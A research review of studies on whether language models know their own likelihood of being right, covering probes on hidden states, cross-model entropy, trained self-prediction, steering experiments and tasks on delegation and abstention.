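Ashuach and colleagues argue that these results don't rule out privileged knowledge, because the models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions. Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths problems.

Suppose Gemma and Llama each get half of the questions right, and are both right or both wrong on 80% of them. A probe on Gemma's hidden states that perfectly predicted Gemma's success would also predict Llama's with an AUROC of 0.80, without any information specific to Llama. Probes on the models' own hidden states scored roughly 0.74 to 0.81 on the factual sets. A probe on another model's hidden states could therefore match these scores by using privileged information about that other model's success.

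To correct for this, the researchers scored the probes only on questions that one of the two models got right and the other got wrong. These disagreement subsets had 1,588 to 2,320 questions per pair of models on TriviaQA, but only 142 to 216 on GSM1K.

The researchers trained the probes on all kinds of questions and selected the disagreements only when scoring the probes. If they had retrained the probes on the disagreements alone, where Llama is right exactly when Gemma is wrong, a probe could have learned to detect Gemma's failures from Gemma's hidden states and report them as Llama's successes.

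Selecting disagreements can also remove the effect of difficulty. In the Rasch model, a standard tool of educational testing, each test-taker has an ability $\theta$, each question has a difficulty $d$, and the log-odds of success are the difference between them:

$$\log\frac{p_A}{1-p_A} = \theta_A - d, \qquad \log\frac{p_B}{1-p_B} = \theta_B - d$$

If A and B succeed independently once the difficulty is fixed, the odds that A is the one who is right when they disagree are

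$$\frac{p_A(1-p_B)}{(1-p_A)\,p_B} = e^{\theta_A-\theta_B}$$

Difficulty cancels out of the ratio between how often only A is right and how often only B is right. On an easy question where A has a 90% chance of being right and B an 80% chance, only A is right 18% of the time and only B 8%, a ratio of 2.25. On a harder question where their chances are 50% and 30.8%, the figures are 34.6% and 15.4%, which give the same ratio. A predictor that used only difficulty would thus have an AUROC of 0.5 on the disagreements. Real models won't fit these equations exactly, but a probe that mostly detects shared difficulty should score near 0.5.

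### A small advantage on factual questions

On the disagreement subsets, each model's own hidden states had an advantage in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, but no advantage on maths. Ashuach and colleagues then added the larger Qwen3-32B, both as a target and as a source of hidden states for predicting the other three models' success, which made the test harder for those three. The table gives the own-model advantage in this harder test. An asterisk marks differences that were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

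| Target model | All questions: Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Disagreements: Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.017* | 0.018* | 0.021* | 0.023 | 0.034* | 0.025* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.002 | 0.000 | −0.012 | 0.032* | 0.018* | 0.020* |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.005 | −0.010 | −0.007 | 0.016 | 0.015* | 0.015* |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.014 | −0.010 | −0.006 | 0.000 | 0.022* | 0.015* |

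On MATH, the same figure for disagreements was between −0.004 and −0.011 for all four models. The significance tests behind the asterisks compared ten rounds of training whose data overlapped, which tends to make differences look more certain than they are.

Ashuach and colleagues summarise the factual advantage as about 5%, which is easy to misread. It appears to be the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the model's own probe closes:

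$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{own}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{borrowed}}}{1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{borrowed}}}$$

For Gemma on TriviaQA, the difference is 0.034 and the share is 6.8%, so the best borrowed probe must have had an AUROC of about 1 − 0.034/0.068 = 0.50, and Gemma's own probe about 0.53. The same calculation for the other factual results of the three smaller models gives AUROCs between about 0.50 and 0.57 for their own probes. So where the models disagree, a model's own hidden states predict its success slightly better than another model's do, but hardly better than guessing.

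Marking errors may account for some of this weakness. The researchers counted a factual answer as right if it contained an accepted name. Marking one model's answer wrongly usually turns an agreement into a disagreement, so these errors make up a larger share of the disagreement subsets than of the full data.

The advantage was near zero or slightly negative in the early layers, became reliably positive about 25% to 40% of the way through the network, and grew from there. When the researchers compared the probes' best layers instead of the averages, the advantage for the three smaller models rose to between 0.03 and 0.08. On MATH it stayed near zero at every depth. On GSM1K the other model's hidden states were mostly better, but that result is uncertain because there were so few disagreements.

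Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the factual signal comes from the model retrieving its own memories, whereas the difficulty of a maths problem lies in its structure, which other models can also detect. This explanation fits the layer results, but they didn't test it by intervening on the model. Even if the explanation is correct, it doesn't answer Cheang and colleagues' objection that a model can recall a real association and still be wrong.

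### Are disagreements a fair test?

Questions on which similar models disagree are unusual. They tend to lie near the limit of what the models can answer, and a model's own hidden states may simply be more robust there. Ashuach and colleagues reply that harder questions should then hurt both kinds of probe equally, but the probes that used another model's hidden states got worse by more.

But borrowed probes could also get worse for another reason. They were trained on all kinds of questions, and on most of these Gemma and Llama succeed or fail together. A probe on Gemma's hidden states may therefore partly predict Gemma's own success, which ranks Llama's answers in the wrong order on the disagreements, where only one of the two models is right. Llama's own probe could then score higher without containing any useful information. On TriviaQA, its AUROC was about 0.50, which is chance level,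 and the best borrowed probe's was about 0.49.

Even under this explanation, hidden states must contain something specific to their model, since Gemma's would have to predict Gemma's success better than they predict Llama's. But Llama's lead could then come from what *Gemma's* hidden states contain. The embedding model would be a fairer comparison on these questions, because it has no successes of its own that its embeddings could predict instead of Llama's.

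### When another model is the better judge

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained whole language models, rather than probes, as predictors. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B with LoRA adapters to predict whether an answer to an MMLU question was correct, and used the probability of "yes" as the score. They trained each model to predict both its own correctness and the other's. They ran one version of the test with the question and answer as input, and another with only the question.

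| Predictor | Whose correctness | AUROC without the answer | AUROC with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3 70B | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.732 | 0.784 |

When the answer was visible, Qwen judged Llama's answers more accurately than Llama did (84.4% to 80.7%). Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's better knowledge of the right answers, since it also scores higher on MMLU (83.5% to 78.3%).

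Without the answer, Qwen was ahead in accuracy by only 78.2% to 77.6%, which the researchers treat as a tie. Accuracy is not very informative here, because Llama gets 78.3% of the questions right and always predicting success would therefore do about as well as either model. The AUROCs show that both predictors had learned something, but these are also nearly equal.

One can separate an own-model advantage from a predictor's general ability by comparing the two self-predictions with the two cross-predictions. Writing $A_{QL}$ for the AUROC when Qwen predicts Llama's correctness, the average advantage is

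$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(A_{QQ} + A_{LL}) - (A_{QL} + A_{LQ})\bigr]$$

A predictor that is generally better adds the same amount to both brackets. The result is about +0.01 without the answer and about −0.02 with it. Xiao and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B give +0.01 and −0.01. With roughly 3,500 test questions, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.01, so the positive values could be due to chance, but they are about as large as the advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found with probes. The negative values may arise because a model that makes a mistake is likely to make it again when judging the answer.

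Models without fine-tuning were also not especially good at judging their own answers. Among five models that judged one another, Qwen3-8B was the best judge of every model's answers. Its AUROC was 0.844 on Mistral 7B's answers, while Mistral's was 0.633 on its own. Qwen3-8B's lowest AUROC, 0.794, was on its own answers.

Records of other models' successes can help a model predict its own. Qwen3-8B predicted its own correctness with an AUROC of 0.835 after training on its own record, and 0.867 after training on the records of eight models. The second version was trained on eight times as many examples, so the comparison shows that other models' records help, but not that they help more than additional examples from Qwen3-8B would.

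*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a similar result for a different kind of prediction, judging claims about a model's own behaviour. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B each learned from data about itself and from data about the other, and each judged claims about the other model as well as that model did.

### Output probabilities from a second model

A hard question can spread out every model's output probabilities, so the entropy of one model's output may measure something that another model could also supply.

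Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, used this to predict the correctness of models that didn't reveal their probabilities. They scored GPT-4's answer to a multiple-choice question by the probability that Llama 2 70B gave to its own answer, even when the two answers differed. Such a score can only reflect something about the question. The table gives average AUROCs over 12 sets of questions.

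| Model that answered | Its own stated confidence | Llama 2's probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.514 | 0.708 |
| Claude v1.3 | 0.637 | 0.671 |
| GPT-4 | 0.646 | 0.657 |

Llama 2 70B was a better stand-in for GPT-4 than the 13B version, and its successes correlated more strongly with GPT-4's (0.39 versus 0.19). A natural explanation for both results is that questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another. The three models didn't return token probabilities, so the researchers couldn't test whether the models' own probabilities would have worked better than Llama 2's.

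*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) made that comparison with open models. One model answered, and a second model processed the question and the answer without generating any text. Gorbett and Jana then computed entropy and perplexity over the answer's tokens, once from each model's probabilities. This involved no training. The AUROCs are averages over 14 or 15 pairs of models.

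| | Entropy: own | second model's | Perplexity: own | second model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.595 | 0.625 | 0.607 | 0.727 |
| TriviaQA with a passage | 0.732 | 0.743 | 0.658 | 0.656 |
| TriviaQA without a passage | 0.779 | 0.738 | 0.687 | 0.750 |
| GSM8K | 0.584 | 0.621 | 0.533 | 0.623 |

On average, a second model's entropy predicted success about as well as the answering model's own, and on MMLU its perplexity predicted success considerably better. Some questions being hard for both models can't fully explain this, because the second model was given the first model's answer and was nearly always the more accurate of the two. It may have assigned a wrong answer a low probability because it could answer the question correctly itself, much as Qwen could correct Llama.

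The pairs with similar accuracy are more informative about privileged knowledge. The two models' accuracies were within five percentage points in five combinations of pair and dataset. In four of these, the answering model's own entropy predicted its success better than either the second model's entropy or its perplexity. For example, Mistral 7B and OLMo 7B were equally accurate on MMLU. In predicting whether Mistral's answers were correct, Mistral's entropy had an AUROC of 0.720, compared with 0.605 for OLMo's entropy and 0.584 for OLMo's perplexity.

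So output probabilities also seem to contain information about a model's success that an equally able model's probabilities lack. The advantage is larger than the one Ashuach and colleagues found for hidden states, but the two aren't comparable because theirs was measured from the question alone and only on disagreements. Mistral was also the answering model in three of the five cases. A second model can also penalise a correct answer for unfamiliar wording, a problem Gorbett and Jana acknowledge for perplexity.

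A second model's probabilities may be less useful on long tasks. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) used Qwen3.8 27B to score agents' actions, and every method it tried for combining the model's log-probabilities was poor at separating successes from failures. The probability of a whole action was nearly always close to zero because the actions were long.

None of these studies ran the equivalent of the hidden-state test for entropy, which would mean training one predictor on each model's entropy with the same labels and scoring them only on disagreements.

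### How much of a model's uncertainty is shared

A more direct approach is to measure how strongly one model's uncertainty correlates with other models' failures. Bao, Cui and colleagues did this in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026), using eight models and 500 problems from each of two sets of competition maths. For each model, they defined a problem's difficulty as the share of the *other* models that got it wrong. The table gives rank correlations with this difficulty, averaged over the models tested.

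| | E2H-AMC | HARP | Both sets, only problems the model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.262 | 0.236 | 0.142 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.508 | 0.509 | 0.437 |
| Length of the solution | 0.489 | 0.573 | 0.535 |

Semantic entropy thus reflects a good deal of shared difficulty, even among problems that the model solves. Token entropy reflects much less, but the rest is not necessarily privileged knowledge, since token entropy also varies with the model's choice of wording.

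Different models also seem to say mostly the same things about their own ability. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer each question, allowing only yes or no. On factual questions, a single underlying scale explained most of the variation in their replies, and the models differed mainly in how readily they said yes.

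The researchers then asked individual models the same thing 20 times per question and used each model's share of yes replies as a score. In six of seven comparisons, the average reply of all the models predicted an individual model's success better than this score did. For Claude 3 Haiku on factual questions from SQuAD, the average reply had an AUROC of 0.750, and the model's own score had an AUROC of 0.622. The seventh comparison was nearly a tie.

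Agreement among the models again made the predictions look better than they were. On the SQuAD questions, the shared scale of confidence correlated at 0.59 with a similar scale of actual performance. The correlation fell to 0.23 after Moran and Whiting removed the questions on which nearly all the models gave the same reply or had the same result.

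## What models learn when trained to state their own accuracy

With most of the predictors compared so far, an outside observer estimates from a model's hidden states or probabilities whether the model will be right. A model might also use such a signal itself, for example by declining questions it would probably get wrong, or report it when someone asks how sure it is.

### Predicting, using and reporting

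An observer's success doesn't establish that the model does either of these things. The observer's probe has weights fitted to labelled answers, and the model may have nothing equivalent. To show that a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and check that the model's behaviour changes too.

A model could also use a signal about its own accuracy to decline questions it would get wrong, yet still answer "95%" whenever anyone asks for its confidence. Another model could give low confidence for a question about an obscure poet because its training data present such questions as hard, without using any signal about its own answer.

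### Ten models trained to predict their accuracy

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) studied what a model learns when trained to predict its own accuracy. They trained ten open-weight models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro (a range of academic subjects), MedMCQA (medicine) and arithmetic problems they generated. Two of these three sources came in both four-option and ten-option versions, which made five datasets. They held out whole topics, such as philosophy and ophthalmology, for testing.

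The models had to choose an option directly, without reasoning first, so the researchers could read off the probability of every option. They define accuracy on a question as the probability of the correct option. Output consistency measures how concentrated the probabilities are, whichever option they favour:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\ln M}$$

Here $H(p)$ is the entropy over the $M$ options. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability.

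The training resembled that for P(IK). A linear probe at the end of the network learned to predict accuracy from the question and its options, while small adapters changed the layers below. The probe gives its prediction as a number, not in words. Because the adapted copy can no longer answer questions, it learns to predict the accuracy of a separate network, the unmodified original.

On the held-out topics, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.73 with accuracy. Before training, the percentages that the models gave in words had a correlation of 0.04. Training may not account for all of this gain, because the two figures come from different ways of asking. The researchers also gave the models raw text, without the chat format that most of them were trained to expect.

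### A confident error that consistency can't catch

One of the arithmetic problems is 48,213 × 87, which equals 4,194,531. The table shows three invented examples of how a model might spread its probability over the four options.

| | 4,134,231 | 4,194,531 (correct) | 4,194,831 | 4,164,531 | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
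| Confident and wrong | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| Guessing | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

The first two rows have the same consistency, so a predictor that uses only consistency must give them the same score. Suppose the model is right on 80% of the questions where it is this confident. The prediction with the smallest squared error is then 0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.78, which is 0.19 too low for the right answer and 0.77 too high for the wrong one.

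Qwen3.5-9B showed this pattern on the held-out medical questions. Its predictions were close to its accuracy when it was confidently right, but far too high on many questions where its accuracy was near zero. It never predicted less than 25%, the chance level, although its accuracy was often lower. Its predictions correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The reverse was true on four-option arithmetic, where the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy.

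### Which signal the predictions follow

Yax and colleagues summarise the comparison as a difference between two correlations:

$$\Delta r = r(\text{prediction}, \text{accuracy}) - r(\text{prediction}, \text{consistency})$$

For Qwen3.5-9B, this value is −0.13 on the medical questions and +0.15 on arithmetic. The researchers tested every trained model on all five datasets to see how the value changes on less familiar material. They also retrained the models with the probe in the middle of the network, because consistency can be computed directly from the logits and a probe at the end might have picked it up from the prepared output.

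| Trained on | Tested on | Δr, probe at the end | Δr, probe in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 | +0.01 |
| Arithmetic | MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA | −0.14 | −0.07 |
| MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA | All five datasets | −0.13 | −0.13 |

When models were trained on arithmetic, their predictions tracked accuracy on other arithmetic problems but consistency on other tasks. Moving the probe to the middle layers lowered the average correlation with accuracy from 0.73 to 0.55. The predictions still tracked consistency there, so that relationship didn't just reflect the finished output. Accuracy's advantage over consistency on arithmetic mostly disappeared, so it must depend on something in the later layers.

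The two signals also appeared at different times. On MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, the correlation with consistency peaked early in training and then stayed stable. Later, the predictions matched accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but stayed closer to consistency on the held-out topics. On arithmetic, the early phase was very short.

Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to the test questions' distance from the training data. The held-out arithmetic problems multiply a number of up to five digits by a single digit, and the training problems include both longer multiplications and additions of the same size. The training data contain nothing as similar to the philosophy and ophthalmology questions. Across 38,581 test questions, the predictions moved from accuracy towards consistency as questions became less similar to the training questions, with a correlation of 0.49. With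 the probe in the middle, where predictions had largely stopped tracking accuracy on arithmetic, this correlation fell to 0.07. Arithmetic therefore probably accounts for much of the relationship with distance.

### First-person and third-person knowledge

Yax and colleagues call tracking consistency a first-person form of self-monitoring, because it relies on a property of the model's own state that is available for any question. They consider tracking accuracy closer to third-person knowledge, because the model learns from its record how well it does on certain questions, as an outside observer could. That record is of little help on a new subject.

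Yax and colleagues argue that consistency is the best available guide on unfamiliar questions, since a model can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, likewise notes that a model can't compute its own accuracy without an outside source of correct answers. Yax and colleagues compare their result with an experiment in which people's confidence in what they saw followed their self-consistency more closely than their accuracy. The parallel is loose because that experiment defined self-consistency as the chance of giving the same answer again.

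The third-person account doesn't fully explain the arithmetic result. All the held-out problems belong to one category, so a model that knew only its average accuracy there would make the same prediction for every problem. A correlation of 0.99 requires much more detailed knowledge. The adapted copy may have learned which digits lead to errors, or it may have become better at arithmetic and learned to recognise the right option. The researchers didn't test either possibility.

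The first-person account also has a gap, because the experiment doesn't test whether one model can predict another's accuracy. Bao and colleagues found that much of a model's semantic entropy reflects difficulty shared with other models. A network could therefore predict consistency to some extent by estimating how hard a question is for models in general. One could train a copy of Qwen to predict Llama's accuracy and check whether, on unfamiliar topics, its predictions follow Llama's consistency or Qwen's. If they followed Qwen's, that would be good evidence that the network reads its own state.

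### A representation of entropy that doesn't control entropy

A model can detect its own consistency only if its internal state represents how spread out its predictions are. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found such a representation in Llama 3.1 70B. They sorted hidden states at layer 21 of 80 by the entropy of the next-token distribution and averaged the states in each group. The averages lay along a curve in order of entropy, so the hidden state roughly indicates the output's uncertainty long before the last layer.

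They then pushed the hidden states in layers 4 to 20 towards different points on this curve. The target values spanned 0.93 nats, but the model's actual output entropy moved by only 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 on web text. Pushing along another curve did have a large effect. It represents surprise, the negative log-probability of the token the model has just read, which is 3.9 nats for a token that had a probability of 0.02. Moving the hidden states towards higher surprise raised the output entropy. (The researchers used different layers and strengths for this test, so the two effects aren't exactly comparable.)

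G. and Lindsey conclude that the entropy representation is not causal, which is right for output entropy, but the representation could still affect the model's stated confidence or its willingness to answer. A signal used for monitoring needn't control what it monitors. Moving the needle of a fuel gauge doesn't change the amount of fuel, though it may change what the driver does. The study didn't test whether changing the representation affects the model's stated confidence or willingness to answer.

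In another of its experiments, Llama's report did not depend on these signals. The researchers sometimes wrote the beginning of Llama's reply themselves and asked it whether they had done so. For instance, they asked it to think of a food and started its reply with "Haggis is". On five such topics, Llama gave "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. They then replaced the stored information about each question with that from a question the reply matched, such as a request to describe haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 on four topics and to 0.16 on the fifth.

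Applying only the part of this change along the entropy and surprise directions left the verdict the same, while applying the remaining part reproduced the whole effect. Llama's output entropy responds to surprise, but its explicit report relied on different information. That report was about who wrote a text, so reports about accuracy may work differently.

### Changing a model's confidence

Experiments on declining to answer give more direct evidence that models use their confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and later repeated the questions with a fifth option to abstain. A model's confidence in the first round predicted when it would abstain in the second, even after the researchers controlled for question difficulty. Confidence stated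 in words improved the prediction, although it was worse than the output probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

For Gemma 3 27B, they also computed the difference between the average hidden states in confident and unconfident trials. Adding this vector made the model abstain less often, and subtracting it made it abstain more often. However, they sorted the trials by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in the option to abstain. The vector may therefore partly encode a preference for answering over abstaining, which would make its effect on abstention less surprising.

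A similar doubt applies to *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026), because the researchers picked their confidence vector for its effect on backtracking. Adding the vector just after a model proposed an answer changed whether the model went back on that answer, and did so more reliably than rewording the proposal to sound unsure.

Stated confidence also depends on internal states. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), adding a vector at the token next to the answer raised or lowered the confidence the model later stated. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a vector built by contrasting high and low values had a roughly linear effect on stated confidence. These results don't show that the internal states track accuracy, since a vector that simply favours large numbers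 would have the same effect.

### Accepting work for a dollar

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested models' self-reports and decisions without examining their internal states. Models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 Python tasks, then attempted them. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most still tended to give higher estimates to the tasks they solved than to those they failed (AUROC above 0.5). Larger and newer models were generally no better at distinguishing the two, except within the Claude family.

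In a second experiment, the researchers offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. A model gained $1 if it accepted a contract and succeeded, lost $1 if it accepted and failed, and got nothing if it declined. For an estimated chance of success $\hat p$, the expected profit is

$$\hat p - (1 - \hat p) = 2\hat p - 1$$

so accepting makes sense whenever $\hat p$ is above 0.5. A model that estimates 0.8 expects to earn 60 cents. If its real chance is 0.4, it will lose 20 cents on average.

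Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were roughly consistent with their estimates, assuming some risk aversion. This suggests that the estimates reflect whatever guides the decisions. However, the researchers asked for both together, and a model may make its decision match the number it has just written. The estimates were also too high, which made the decisions worse.

Half of the contracts were within each model's ability, so accepting all of them earned nothing on average. If a model accepts a share $T$ of the contracts it can fulfil and a share $F$ of the others, its average profit per contract is $(T-F)/2$. With shares of 65% and 35%, for example, it earns 15 cents. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose even though its AUROC did not. Like the smallest model in the logic test, it mainly needed a different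 threshold. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many contracts and earned about nothing.

Seeing more of the work didn't reliably improve models' predictions of their own success. On longer software tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and reasoning models did no better than the others. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found similar problems on 100 harder tasks. When GPT-5.2-Codex reviewed solutions written by the same model, it predicted a 73% success rate, but the actual rate was 35%. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 77% and 22%. For predictions made before any work began, three models had AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.64, with intervals too wide to distinguish them clearly from guessing.

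### The Delegate Game

A model asked for a percentage may write whatever number sounds suitable. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoids this with the Delegate Game, which borrows from research on animals. A model first sees how a teammate did on some questions. It then sees a similar question and either answers it or hands it to the teammate, trying to maximise the team's score.

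Suppose the model and its teammate each know the answers to half the questions. If the model answers exactly the ones it knows and hands over the rest, and the teammate gets half of those right, the team scores 75%. If the model hands over questions at random, the team scores 50%.

Ackerman compared the models' choices to keep or hand over questions with their success on the same questions in an earlier test, controlling for visible features such as question length and topic. Many models chose somewhat sensibly, but the partial correlation with earlier success did not exceed 0.3 for any of 17 models on four sets of questions. For models that returned token probabilities, the choices were more closely related to the entropy of the earlier answers, with partial correlations of up to nearly 0.5. Ackerman takes this as a sign that the models use an internal signal related to entropy.

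The choices also depended on visible features of the questions, and nearly 30% of the features that significantly predicted a model's choices predicted them in the wrong direction. For example, several models tended to hand over factual questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on those. Some models also had poor thresholds for handing over questions. An interim report on the game, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, found that Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash handed over too many and GPT-4.1 too few. In Ackerman's later tests, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what the better player would have achieved alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the four sets.

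### Self-descriptions that fit other models equally well

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether a model's judgement fits that model better than it fits others, which none of the behavioural tests above checks. They used 12 models and nine tests of behaviour, from general ability to giving in to a user's pushback. Each test had many conditions, such as different school subjects, and the models predicted their own rates for each condition. The table shows average correlations between predicted and measured rates.

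| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model about "capable AI agents in general", given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Average of what other models predict about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
| Average measured behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

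The averages over other models have an advantage because averaging removes some of the noise in individual predictions, so a fairer comparison uses one model's predictions at a time. These predictions had a correlation of 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with the behaviour of other models. On tests where a high rate is harmful, the models did predict lower rates for themselves than for AI agents in general, by 0.15.

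Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at the predictions they were trained to make, but training changed their behaviour as well, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before. Yax and colleagues avoided this problem by predicting the accuracy of the original, unmodified model.

### Limited self-knowledge or general knowledge about questions

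On one reading, these models have a weak but real form of self-knowledge. Their confidence predicts when they abstain or delegate, even after researchers control for visible features, and changing their internal states changes both what they do and how confident they say they are. This reading is compatible with overconfidence, because a model can set its threshold for answering too low and still tend to give its correct answers higher confidence than its wrong ones.

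On the other reading, the models have learned which questions tend to be hard and apply this to themselves. This explains why their predictions fit other models almost as well as themselves and why they rely on misleading features. It also explains why Xiao and colleagues' trained models, given only the question, predicted each other's success about as well as their own. The Delegate Game results fit this reading too, because Ackerman's controls didn't include how other models did on the same questions. Kumaran and colleagues did control for difficulty, but they measured it with GPT-4o for all four models, which misses anything that makes a question hard for one of the others but not for GPT-4o.

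Blandfort and Pawar's result is weaker evidence against self-knowledge of ability than it may seem. They estimate the part of a behaviour that is specific to a model as

$$1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

where $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average, and $c$ is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. With values of 0.6 and 0.8, the share would be 44%. For ability in different subjects it was only about 4%, since models find largely the same subjects hard. A model with perfect self-knowledge could hardly have done better there than one with only general knowledge.

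Individual questions leave more room for a difference between models, since similar models disagree on about a fifth of factual questions. Researchers could score the Delegate Game only on questions where the models disagree, as Ashuach and colleagues did with probes for privileged knowledge. A model whose choices were based only on how hard questions are in general should then do little better than chance at choosing which ones to answer itself.
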